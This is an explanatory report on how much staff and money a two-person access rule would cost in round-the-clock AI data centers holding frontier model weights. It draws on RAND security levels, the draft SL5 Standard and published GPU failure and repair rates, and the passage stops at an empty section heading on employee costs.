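# Staffing and operating costs of two-person access in round-the-clock AI data centers

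## What would a two-person access rule require of an AI data center?

A two-person access rule forbids anyone from being in a protected room without a second authorized person present. Armed forces and nuclear operators have used such rules for decades, and governments apply them to rooms that hold especially sensitive material. Some proposed security standards for frontier AI (the most capable models of their time) would extend the practice to data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run those models. The rule would protect the models' weights, which are sets of numbers held in rooms that operate day and night.

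The cost of a two-person access rule depends on how many rooms it covers, how often people enter them, who counts as the second person, and whether anyone has to be inside when there is no work to do. There is no known published measurement of that cost in an AI data center, so any estimate has to be calculated from figures collected for other purposes. The estimate can only be as precise as the wording of the rule.

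### Why the protected room can be a whole hall

Weights are the values that a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer. A study of weight protection by the American research organization RAND (2024) focuses on them because they are the product of the computing, data and research that went into the model, and because anyone who has them can run the model cheaply. According to RAND, some frontier models already take up a terabyte of storage or more.

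A terabyte of weights does not fit on one chip. Developers train such models on GPU clusters, which consist of thousands of servers with several accelerators in each. An accelerator is a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing a terabyte of weights takes at least thirteen of them, and training needs much more memory for intermediate results. Training software therefore splits the weights across many servers. It usually also repeats this arrangement many times so that different groups of servers can work on different data. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the fast network between the accelerators as what turns them from isolated machines into a single system.

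An illustrative site has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 eight-accelerator servers, split evenly among four separately locked halls, with 3,125 servers in each. Each of its workers puts in 1,800 productive hours a year. During a large training run, almost any server may hold a slice of the weights, and the scheduling software may move that slice elsewhere after a fault. The entire hall is therefore a weight-holding room, meaning a room whose machines store a protected model's weights or have them loaded.

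A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold more than half of a one-terabyte model. RAND considers it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights needs protecting, but warns that a quarter might be enough to carry dangerous capabilities. The share on any given server changes from job to job, so a door lock can't separate servers that hold a large share from those that don't. Unless the operator builds smaller locked zones or locks the racks themselves, the smallest area the rule can cover is the whole hall.

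The rule applies to everyone who enters a hall, whatever their job, including someone who has come only to look at a leaking pipe. Technicians replace servers, cables and network parts. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so this work is frequent. Facilities engineers maintain the power and cooling equipment in the same space. Guards patrol, and vendors send engineers to work on equipment they made or have under warranty.

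### RAND's levels, from locked doors to supervised access

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to withstand. The benchmark measures for each level include those of the levels below it. Levels 1 and 2 amount to an ordinary well-run commercial data center, with guards, a list of authorized people and a visitor log. Physical access requirements become stricter from level 3 up.

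| RAND level | Attackers in view | Main measures for physical access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | More guarding, by people and by electronic systems; meticulous logs of all access; no devices near the machines |
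| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | More guarding again; "supervised access for everyone"; routine, rigorous device inspections |

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most for staffing. Under the measures listed for levels 3 and 4, an authorized technician can enter alone at three in the morning, provided the door records the entry. Level 5 requires supervision for everyone, so even authorized staff can no longer be inside unwatched. This does not necessarily amount to a two-person access rule, since the supervisor could be a guard with no authority over the equipment, or conceivably someone watching through a camera.

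Budget planners could easily overlook how the levels interact. At level 3, RAND gives an hourly sweep as an example of a frequent sweep for intruders. If that means a guard walking through each of the four halls at the illustrative site, it comes to 4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 walks a year. The sweeps still apply at level 5, where the guard must also be supervised, so each walk takes two people instead of one, before counting any repair work. Cameras and motion sensors might replace the walks if whoever judges compliance accepts them as a sweep.

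RAND's benchmarks are reference points, not obligations. They rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more on the lower levels than on the upper two. The most controversial measures at levels 4 and 5 were those the experts expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of both the benefit and the harm varied widely. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. That level puts security ahead of availability, which would be a difficult principle to follow when the second person does not turn up for a night shift.

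### The rule in the SL5 Standard

The more exact wording comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project named after RAND's top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). The group wants frontier laboratories to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. Its main product so far is the SL5 Standard. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the document as version 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4, 2026. No version 0.2 appears to have been released.

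The standard is an overlay, a layer of extra guidance on top of NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The relevant control is PE-2(3), "Restrict Unescorted Access". NIST's original version only requires an escort for people who lack a clearance or authorization that the organization picks. The task force added the second person in its supplemental guidance, which has three parts.

- Only people in the top vetting tier may enter unescorted.
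- "Two authorized individuals must be present at all times", which the standard labels two-person integrity.
- Everyone else, expressly including vendors and people in the second-highest tier, needs continuous escort by someone in the top tier, with a log of all their activities.

The tiers are called Sensitivity Levels and run from SenL-1, for baseline corporate access, to SenL-5, for the people with custody of the weights. Someone in the top tier, called a custodian here, may enter a weight-holding room without an escort. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The top two tiers also require interviews with the candidate and with references. Custodians are monitored intensively, screened again every 13 months (compared with 18 for SenL-1 staff), and subject to restrictions that continue after they leave the job. The task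 force concedes that private vetting has inherent limits, and it has not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens or how much monitoring is feasible under the laws of California and Illinois.

These requirements affect cost because of whom they exclude. A technician in SenL-4 counts as a visitor for access, even after years at the site, and so do facilities engineers and guards. An operator can put its whole hands-on workforce through the top tier, which makes each worker slower to hire and harder to replace, or it can keep a smaller group of custodians who spend their shifts escorting other people. Most sites would presumably do some of each. The task force's aim that a laboratory should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so adds some pressure. A site that starts recruiting and vetting custodians on the day of the decision would have only those six months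 to fill every shift.

The two-person rule covers more than the GPU halls. It applies to what the standard calls Red Zones, hardened enclosures that must contain any system with network access to the protected information. A room of workstations on the same network would count, even if it held no model weights. The models run in Weight Enclaves inside the Red Zones, and the task force lists as an open question whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answer could greatly affect the cost of the rule, though PE-2(3) currently applies the two-person requirement from the edge of the Red Zone.

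A separate control in the same document, AC-3(2), requires two people to authorize sensitive commands, such as operations on the weights. NIST calls this dual authorization or two-person control, and it is easy to confuse with paired access. Two engineers in different cities can satisfy it remotely, so it does not require anyone to enter a data hall and has almost no effect on repair costs.

### Two gaps in the wording

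"Present at all times" can be read in two ways. Under the literal, standing-watch reading, two authorized people must be in each hall at every hour of the year. This would be very expensive, since the illustrative site would need eight people in its four halls even when there was nothing to fix. Under the occupied-room reading, the requirement applies only while somebody is inside. An empty locked hall complies, but nobody may enter it alone, and if one of the two people inside leaves, even briefly to fetch a part, the other must leave too unless a third takes over.

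The occupied-room reading is very probably the intended one. The sentence is part of a control about who may enter. The standard also requires motion sensors inside Red Zones to detect intrusion, and these would be of little use if two people were always moving around in the room. The reading also fits government practice elsewhere. GCSB, the agency that issues New Zealand's government security manual, uses the term no-lone-zone for an area where at least one other person witnesses every action, and an empty room has no actions to witness. Still, a cautious assessor could hold an operator to the literal words, and the difference in staff is large enough that both readings need a cost estimate.

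GCSB's definition requires witnessing, which is a stronger demand than presence. In a hall of 3,125 servers, two technicians could both be "present" while working at opposite ends, out of each other's sight. The pair would then do two repairs in the time of one, and the rule would cost very little on a busy shift. If each has to watch what the other does, half of the labor goes into watching. The standard does not specify which it requires, but it uses the phrase "two-person integrity", which in GCSB's usage means witnessing.

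The second gap is how many custodians must accompany a visitor, such as a vendor's engineer who arrives to work on a cooling unit. The escort clause requires "a SenL-5 holder", in the singular, so one custodian might be enough. Under this one-custodian reading, there are two people in the room, one of them fully vetted. But the preceding clause requires two *authorized* individuals, and the engineer is hard to count as one of them, since visitors need an escort because they lack authorization. Under this two-custodian reading, the visit takes two custodians and there are three people in the room.

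Neither reading is obviously wrong. In favor of one custodian, GCSB lets an unlisted visitor into a Top Secret area with a single escort from the list of people who may enter alone, although that rule is for Top Secret areas in general and not for no-lone-zones. The SL5 Standard's control on dual authorization also requires only that at least one of the people approving an operation on the weights be a custodian, so the standard seems to allow mixed pairs for some purposes. The purpose of the rule favors two custodians, because a custodian alone with a visitor is watched only by someone who may not know what the custodian is supposed to be doing.

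The choice of reading affects how the operator staffs repairs as well as how it handles vendors. Under the one-custodian reading, a custodian and an ordinary SenL-4 technician make a valid pair for any repair, so the site needs perhaps one top-tier person per job. Under the two-custodian reading, the technician would be a third person on the job, and the operator would do better to vet technicians to the top tier and send them in pairs.

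### Who has to follow it

The SL5 Task Force's standard does not currently bind anyone. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project's main output as a draft technical standard, and Thiergart and colleagues expect significant refinement and invite comments from laboratories, agencies and data center operators. A company's own security officers would certify compliance, and the drafters are unsure how much assurance that gives. The standard would become binding only if a laboratory adopted it, a customer wrote it into a contract or a government took it over.

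The federal document closest to the subject neither endorses nor rejects two-person access. Guo and Tomlinson's paper, which NIST released for comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026, as SP 800-239, covers user access, management, computation and storage in the computing environment of AI data centers. It leaves the site perimeter, the building and personnel to a related initiative. NIST might take a position on paired access there, but it has not yet published that guidance. Even a finished version would be voluntary for private companies.

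The laboratories have said more publicly about requiring two people to approve access than about requiring two people to be present. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among them. That resembles the dual-authorization control but includes no commitment about who is present in a data hall. No frontier laboratory is known to have publicly promised to keep two people in every occupied room that holds weights. Security engineers from the laboratories take part in the task force's technical work, according to Thiergart and colleagues, but helping to draft a standard does not commit their employers to adopting it.

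A laboratory that rents its space could ask for something close to the rule today. Equinix, a large data center landlord, lists a two-person rule among the optional security features for customers' private leased spaces. The customer submits a custom service order, which Equinix reviews for compliance. Approval typically comes with caveats that the customer must accept before work begins.

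## How often does a GPU cluster need a person to touch the hardware?

Under the occupied-room reading, a two-person access rule costs very little on a day when nobody enters a hall, so the estimate depends heavily on how often someone has to enter. Published failure rates make that look very frequent. Lablup, whose software managed a Korean training cluster, quotes an estimate in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the interval at 15 to 18 minutes. At those rates, the illustrative site would have between 48 and 96 failures a day.

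These are counts of interruptions, meaning faults that stop or restart a computing job. Most end without anyone touching the hardware, and only those that need a physical repair lead to a paired entry. Operators publish interruption counts fairly often but almost never publish repair counts, so the repair rate has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

### From alarm to repair ticket

Suppose a GPU in one of the halls stops responding at three in the morning. Nvidia's driver records in the server's log that the GPU has "fallen off the bus", along with a numeric fault code called an XID. Monitoring software at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detects a lost GPU in about ten seconds, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

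When a GPU fails, the first priority is to get the training job running again, because one dead GPU can leave thousands of healthy ones idle. ByteDance's control software stops the job, removes the suspect server and restarts the work on a standby machine from a saved copy of the model's state. When the cause is less obvious, the software runs tests, and if they find nothing, it restarts the job on the same machines. Across 19 large training jobs, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster where the equivalent share was 73 percent. The paper calls these cases hardware-operable failures, meaning that the job dies but the same GPUs can carry on without a reset, repair or replacement.

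The suspect server is now out of service, but nobody needs to visit it yet. Operators usually let any other jobs on the machine finish, then reset the GPU or reboot the server remotely. According to Lablup's list of fault codes, restarting the software is enough for a memory page fault or a contained memory error, while errors on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, call for a GPU reset. Even a GPU that has fallen off the bus gets a reboot, although Lablup also suggests that this code should halt automatic retries and alert an operator. The list puts resets and reboots under "hardware action required", which a budget planner could easily misread as meaning that a technician must visit.

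If the reboot doesn't help, the server needs a diagnosis. Wen and colleagues describe the procedure at Google, where a machine that has gone offline first runs workloads and stress tests for many hours. If it fails them, diagnostic software tries to identify the faulty part from more than 100 replaceable ones, then sends an instruction to a technician. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first takes the processor out and puts it back in (a "reseat"), then replaces it, then replaces the motherboard. The machine goes through the tests again after each attempt. After a set number of failed rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

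Each round can mean another paired entry. A technician who reseats a card in the morning may not learn until the evening that it needs replacing, and waiting in the hall for the result would tie up two people for hours. Wen and colleagues report that a single reseat resolves many failures, but they don't give the average number of rounds. In a live trial, their new diagnostic system cut mean repair time by 18 percent across 225 repair cases on H100 servers and by 16 percent across 2,567 cases on Google's own chips. Repair time here runs from the detection of a fault to the machine's return to service, or close to it. Some of the saving presumably came from fewer visits, but the trial didn't measure them.

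### What the recent studies counted

Lablup's report is the most detailed on fairly new hardware. It covers 63 servers with a total of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failure events: five NVLink errors, two memory errors, two GPUs that had dropped off the bus, one control-processor timeout, two unreachable machines and five miscellaneous problems such as slowdowns. They replaced at least one GPU, which the server had stopped recognizing even though no fault code had appeared. Lablup doesn't say how many of the other faults required someone to work on the hardware, or how long any repair took.

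The trouble was also concentrated in a few machines. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all the times that a server was left out of a large job, often because operators suspected a problem and had set it aside. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a similar pattern on another system, where one server lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months and another did so twice in about a month. A fleet-wide average therefore hides the few servers that technicians deal with repeatedly.

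*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Over 855 days, its A40 and A100 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, an average of one per server every 67 hours of operation. At that rate, the illustrative site would log about 4,500 errors a day, far too many for the count to be useful in planning visits. One type of memory error made up 61 percent of Delta's errors, and one defective GPU produced nearly all of those.

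Delta's staff drain a faulty server of jobs, reboot it and run a health check, and they replace the GPU only if that fails. Servicing a server took a mean of 0.3 hours (18 minutes), far too short for the typical case to have involved a new GPU. Service could also take much longer without any repair. In one incident, 23 hours passed between the start of draining and the end of the reboot. Cui and colleagues don't report how many GPUs the staff replaced. Their H100 results are preliminary. They cover 112 errors since August 2024, 70 of which carried a code that Nvidia doesn't explain in detail in its manual.

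The gap between interruptions and hardware faults is widest on a cluster that serves finished models to users. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, followed an Nvidia cluster with 783 B200 GPUs and 135 smaller ones for 18 weeks. They counted 5,762 restarts, about 46 a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. At least 4,443 restarts left the GPU intact, and only three recorded faults required at least a GPU reset. They don't report how many parts were replaced, so the number of technician visits is unknown, but it was almost certainly far lower than the number of restarts.

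ByteDance's figures are more useful because they come from large-scale training jobs. In three months, 778,135 jobs had about 55,000 incidents. Only 311 of these involved the symptoms that most suggest broken hardware (GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs and disk faults), while engineers caused 9,582 by restarting jobs to change code or data. The 311 is probably an undercount of hardware problems, since a faulty chip can also cause a general software error.

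Wan and colleagues also describe two jobs that each ran on 9,600 GPUs in 1,200 servers. In the first, which lasted three months, 143 incidents ended with the eviction of one or more servers, and in the second, 80 did so in one month. An evicted server doesn't always need repair. When the software can't identify the faulty server, it evicts a whole group, typically eight machines of which only one or two are bad, because searching further would keep 9,600 GPUs idle for longer. Wan and colleagues don't say how many evicted servers needed physical work, and the recovery times they report are for the job, which resumes on other machines, not for the evicted servers.

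There is little evidence on how long failed hardware stays out of service. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on newly introduced accelerators, reports that the time to recycle a faulty server fell from 55.5 hours to about 5 as operators automated the process. Those times assume that a replacement is immediately available. Repairs depended mostly on when an outside company could service the accelerators, so actual waits must have been longer.

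### A repair rate for the illustrative site

The older and better-known failure figures also count interruptions. According to Lablup, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. That is one every three hours, or one every 30 minutes when scaled in proportion to 100,000 GPUs. The 15-to-18-minute estimate draws partly on a study of Meta's two research clusters, which had roughly 24,000 A100 GPUs between them. The study covers 11 months and over 150 million GPU-hours, according to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kim and colleagues cite a projection of one failure every 0.23 hours (14 minutes) at 131,072 GPUs, which is equivalent to one every 18 minutes at the illustrative site.

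The closest published figure to a repair rate is for Vela, IBM's cluster of A100 servers. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of hosts (servers, not individual GPUs) crashed per month on average over two years, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates this as 2 to 5 percent of nodes having hardware failures each month, which makes the average and the worst case look like the two ends of a normal range.

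IBM's number is useful because most of these crashes seem to have required someone to work on the hardware. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, followed by faults in NVLink or its switches. In both cases the server stayed out of the cluster until someone, usually from the vendor, fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff replaced failed memory modules, which was relatively quick. The company doesn't give repair times. It keeps about 10 percent of its servers as a pool of working spares so that jobs don't have to wait for repairs.

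At a rate of 2 percent a month, 12,500 servers would need 250 repairs a month, or about 8 a day. At 5 percent, they would need 625, or about 21 a day. The table compares these figures with the other counts, scaled in proportion to the number of servers and assuming eight GPUs per server. None of the daily figures was measured in a cluster of this size.

| What the operator counted | Events per 100 servers a month | Events a day at the illustrative site |
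|---|---|---|
| All failure events (Lablup) | 14.9 | 61 |
| Unexpected interruptions of the Llama 3 run | 11.5 | 47 |
| Incidents ending in eviction, one-month job (Wan and colleagues) | 6.7 | 27 |
| Server crashes at IBM, worst case | 5 | 21 |
| Incidents ending in eviction, three-month job (Wan and colleagues) | 4.0 | 16 |
| Server crashes at IBM, average | 2 | 8 |
| The one confirmed GPU replacement (Lablup) | 0.9 | 4 |

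The top two rows are too high for a repair rate because they include many faults that a restart or reset would clear. The bottom row is a single event on a small cluster and covers only GPUs. ByteDance's evictions are a reasonable check on IBM's crashes because they give a roughly similar figure despite coming from a different company with newer chips and a different way of counting. The evictions could still make the repair rate look too low or too high, since one incident can remove several servers but many of the servers removed are healthy.

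IBM's rate is also an imperfect count of hands-on repairs. It leaves out hardware faults that don't crash the server, such as a dead network port or a failed power feed, and some of the crashes it includes may have needed only a reboot. The rate also comes from A100s, and Kim and colleagues cite a production study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s, although many memory errors don't require anyone to touch the hardware. The most frequent problem on Vela, a slowdown in the PCIe links inside the server, went away after a reset at least 95 percent of the time.

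The illustrative site's low rate is therefore 8 repairs a day, and its high rate is 21. With an interruption every 30 minutes, that is one repair for every two to six interruptions. Each hall would need two repairs a day at the low rate and about five at the high rate, so no one would be in it for much of the time.

Faults don't arrive evenly. Even if they were independent, about one day in a hundred would bring more than 15 repairs at the low rate and more than 32 at the high rate. A shared cause, such as a power fault that takes out a row of servers, would make the worst days worse. New sites should also expect more faults at first. At Google, newly installed machines go through the same cycle of tests and repairs before they enter service, and most of the serious memory errors at Delta happened during its testing phase.

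### Racks, cables and coolant

The newest clusters use rack-scale systems instead of separate eight-GPU servers. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs into one liquid-cooled rack with 18 compute trays and 9 NVLink switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,390 of these racks, containing 25,000 compute trays and 12,500 switch trays. That is three times as many removable units as the illustrative site has servers.

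It is unclear whether this means more repairs. A compute tray holds only four GPUs, and if failures are proportional to the number of chips, the total hardly changes. But if each compute tray failed as often as one of IBM's servers, the site would need 500 to 1,250 tray repairs a month, not counting switch repairs. Liquid cooling adds hoses and couplings that can leak, and pulling out a tray means disconnecting it from coolant, power and data. No operator is known to have published a repair rate for GB200 or GB300 racks, although the hardware is already in heavy use. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs.

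The data on cables are better, and they are reassuring. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of the links between Alibaba's servers and the nearest switches failed per month, along with 0.051 percent of the switches. With one link per GPU, the illustrative site would have 57 failed links a month, or about two a day, plus failures of links higher up in the network. Alibaba's rate is much lower than the one assumed in an estimate cited by *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs. According to that estimate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first failed job within half an hour even if each link between a network card and its switch lasted five years on average, which means nearly 1,700 of 100,000 links would fail every month.

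Some link failures need no visit, because the connection recovers or the cause is in software. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), written by the engineers behind one large operator's in-house network card, attributes about 60 percent of the card's repair events to two software and compatibility problems. Firmware updates fixed both within ten weeks. For optics built in next to the chip, *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes faults that spare lasers and error correction can absorb from device failures that require someone to exchange or service the optical unit.

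Two extra visits a day for cables would add noticeably to the low rate of 8 a day but little to the high rate of 21. Because IBM's figure probably includes some crashes that needed no repair, this report keeps 8 and 21 as the illustrative site's daily totals for all physical repairs, including cables and optics. The high rate is a less reliable upper limit for a site built from NVL72 racks than for one with ordinary servers.

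### Entries without a fault

People also enter data halls when nothing has broken, to install and inspect equipment, clean, and maintain the cooling and power systems. No published count of these visits is known for an AI data hall, so any number is an assumption.

The two-person rule doesn't apply when the first servers are installed, because the hall doesn't contain any weights yet. It would apply to upgrades if crews replaced servers piecemeal in halls still running protected models. Replacing all 12,500 servers this way over five years would mean replacing 2,500 a year, or about seven a day. An operator would more likely move the models out of one hall and refit it in a single project, during which the hall would not be a weight-holding room.

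Inspection and maintenance have to happen while the hall is in use. The low case assumes two routine entries per hall each day, such as a morning inspection and a later cleaning or cooling job. The high case assumes four, which seems more realistic for liquid-cooled halls. For repairs, the low case assumes one visit per fault, while the high case assumes two because the first repair fails its retest.

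| Paired entries a day, all four halls | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| First visits for physical repairs | 8 | 21 |
| Return visits for the same fault | 0 | 21 |
| Inspection, cleaning, cooling and power maintenance | 8 | 16 |
| **Total** | **16** | **58** |

The totals count every job as a separate trip, though a pair already inside could often do several. They also exclude entries by guards. If hourly sweeps for intruders require walking through each hall, they add 96 paired entries a day, more than all the other work combined in either case.

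## How many extra staff does round-the-clock pairing take?

The illustrative site has between 16 and 58 paired entries a day, not counting guards. Assuming each entry takes an hour from door to door, the second-person role requires 16 to 58 hours of labor a day, which is modest for a site with 12,500 servers. But faults can happen at any time, so a second person has to be on site around the clock, including public holidays, whether or not anything breaks.

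Operators budget for round-the-clock work by the post, a position that someone must fill for every hour of a stated period. The relief factor is the number of employees needed to keep one post filled, allowing for days off, leave, sickness and training.

### The relief factor

A year has 8,760 hours, so at 1,800 productive hours per worker, one round-the-clock post takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 4.87 employees. *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015), written as guidance for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and surveys data centers, uses the same method. The operator adds up the hours of maintenance and shift presence for each trade and divides by the productive hours per person. Operators can cover the remaining fraction with overtime or contractors, or round up, but Van Loo advises keeping overtime below 10 percent. Covering the post with four people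 would exceed that limit, since each would have to work 2,190 hours, 22 percent more than 1,800.

A full-time American job pays for 2,080 hours a year. The 1,800 figure allows for 35 eight-hour days away from the post, for example ten public holidays, fifteen days of vacation, four of sickness and six of training. *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, from the scheduling software company Soon, puts the relief factor at 4.47 in the United States and 6.15 in France. The American figure is too low for most employers because Soon deducts only legally required paid leave, and the United States requires none. Jails have studied the problem for longer than data centers have, and the example in CGL Companies' *Staffing Models for Modern Jails* is 1.90 employees for an eight-hour daily post, or 5.7 around the clock.

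| Basis | Productive hours per worker | Employees per round-the-clock post |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, United States | 1,961 | 4.47 |
| The same with 15 days of vacation | 1,841 | 4.76 |
| Illustrative site | 1,800 | 4.87 |
| CGL Companies' jail example | about 1,537 | 5.70 |
| Soon, France | about 1,425 | 6.15 |

Shift length makes little difference to staffing. Three 8-hour shifts and two 12-hour shifts both cover 24 hours, so the relief factor is the same if each worker's annual hours are the same. Longer shifts need slightly fewer staff when handovers are included, because there are fewer of them each day. With a paid half-hour overlap at each change, the factor rises to 5.17 on 8-hour shifts and 5.07 on 12-hour shifts.

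12-hour rosters often change the annual hours too. Four crews commonly split the year, so each worker averages 42 hours a week, or 2,190 hours a year. If each worker is still absent for 280 hours, 1,910 productive hours remain and the factor falls to 4.59. However, the employer pays for more hours per person, some of them probably at overtime rates. If the employer instead counts the 35 days of absence as 12-hour days, each worker is away for 420 hours and the factor is 4.95.

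Turnover raises the number of positions needed per post. Suppose a fifth of the staff leave each year and it takes six months to recruit, vet and train each replacement. At any time, a tenth of the positions are empty or held by someone who can't yet cover the post alone, so the operator needs about 5.4 positions per post. The calculations below use 4.87, which assumes a fully staffed roster.

### Who is already there at night

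The extra headcount depends on how many people the site would have on shift anyway. For data centers built to keep running through maintenance or equipment faults, Van Loo recommends at least one or two qualified operators on site at all hours. One assessed site had two or three people per shift, which Van Loo describes as one of the larger staff counts that the Uptime Institute typically sees. Where downtime could threaten the company's existence, the trade publication Mission Critical Magazine sets a higher minimum of two facilities operators present at all times, and calls for a staff of at least ten to provide them. That is five people per position, which roughly matches the relief factor.

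These figures all cover the staff who look after power and cooling. Technicians who repair servers are usually a separate team, and nobody publishes how many of them work at night at a large AI site. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center may have about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If all 50 worked rotating shifts, each for 1,800 hours a year, about ten would be on site at any moment. The actual number at night must be lower, because managers and many others work only during the day.

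Job advertisements at least show that some AI operators have hardware technicians on site overnight. On Duke Capital Partners' job board, the cloud company Fluidstack advertises a *Hardware Operator* job with 12-hour shifts that rotate between days and nights, while xAI's *Data Center Operations Technician (Night Shift)* job runs from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. The xAI job also includes managing warehouse inventory and returning faulty parts to vendors, so a technician may be busy even when outside the data hall.

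The illustrative site would probably have at least two hardware technicians on every shift, plus two facilities operators. Two technicians provide 48 hours of labor a day. In the low case, 16 one-hour entries by pairs take 32 hours, so the rule might require no extra staff, only a less convenient working day for existing staff. In the high case, 58 one-hour entries by pairs take 116 hours a day, more than two technicians could supply. If technicians worked alone, the same entries would take 58 hours, or 2.4 posts. Pairing doubles that to 4.8 posts and adds nearly 12 employees.

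### Jobs that already take two people

Some of the doubling would happen without the rule, because heavy lifts already bring a second person into the hall. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server weighs nearly 290 pounds, so nobody removes one from a rack alone. Amazon's *Data Center Technician, Data Center Operations*, a night-shift posting, calls for technicians to lift up to 40 pounds regularly and to join group lifts for anything heavier. Fluidstack's figure for solo lifting is also 40 pounds, while CoreWeave's *Data Center Technician* (2025) lists 50 and the xAI posting lists 75. Many other repairs, such as replacing a cable, an optical module or a power supply, are ordinarily one person's work.

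Electrical safety rules add relatively few pairs. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, requires at least two employees for certain jobs on lines and equipment energized above 600 volts. This requirement is in its standard for power generation, transmission and distribution, which extends to equivalent installations at industrial sites and so could cover a data center's high-voltage switchgear. Servers run at lower voltages, for which OSHA's general rules for electrical work contain no blanket two-person requirement, although an employer can impose one.

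The stronger argument for having a pair on shift is about emergencies. A second article in Mission Critical Magazine argues that at least two people are needed to respond safely to power and cooling incidents, and that a lone worker who doesn't wait for help can make matters worse. It adds that a pair can do scheduled maintenance, whereas one person tends to end up just keeping watch. An operator who accepts this is already paying for two facilities staff around the clock and shouldn't count them as a cost of the two-person access rule.

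Those two operators can't be the pair for every server repair, because their shift duties include making rounds, watching the building's control system and answering alarms. If both are in a data hall working on a repair, nobody is watching the control system. But Van Loo notes that these duties don't usually fill a shift, and lists escorting vendors and guests among them, so one of the two could probably serve as the second person for an hour occasionally.

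Where enough people are already on site, the rule mainly changes who may do what. One data center in Van Loo's account had two or three people on every shift, but only two people on its whole staff were qualified to operate and maintain the equipment. A site could easily make the same mistake with its vetted custodians. If the assessor reads the rule as requiring two custodians, a night shift of six technicians with only one custodian can't form a valid pair. At 4.87 people per post, keeping two custodians on every shift takes ten custodians, even if the operator hires nobody new. Doing all the high case's work in pairs of custodians would take about 24 custodians.

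### Three ways to staff the site

If the operator does have to add people, the cheapest arrangement is one extra post shared by the four halls, which takes about 5 employees to fill. The person on duty joins whichever technician has to enter a hall. In the low case, this second person would be inside for 16 hours a day and could cover the work, but only in one hall at a time. A repair in another hall would have to wait unless existing staff could form a second pair. The high case has 58 hours of entries a day, which is more than one post can cover.

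Adding one post in each of the four halls takes about 19 employees in total. The four extra people on shift at any time could cover 96 hours of entries a day, so the high case would keep them busy about 60 percent of the time. The operator might manage with three posts (about 15 employees) if it let these staff move between halls and scheduled inspections and cleaning for quiet hours. An average of 2.5 posts, with three extra people by day and two at night, would leave almost no slack, so on a day with far more faults than average, the queue would grow until the next quiet day.

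Under the standing-watch reading, two people must be in every hall at all times, which makes eight posts and takes about 39 employees. Existing technicians could fill some of the posts if they worked inside the halls all day. With two of them already on each shift, the operator would have to add about 29 employees to fill the other six posts. Meals and toilet breaks require more staff, because leaving one person alone in a hall violates the rule. If each person takes an hour of breaks in a 12-hour shift, and those breaks count among the 1,800 productive hours, covering them takes another 3 employees.

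Pairing guards on the 96 daily sweeps would add a further 24 hours of work a day if each sweep takes 15 minutes. That is one more post, or another 5 employees. The standing watch might make these sweeps redundant, since two people would already be in each hall looking around.

### What an employee costs

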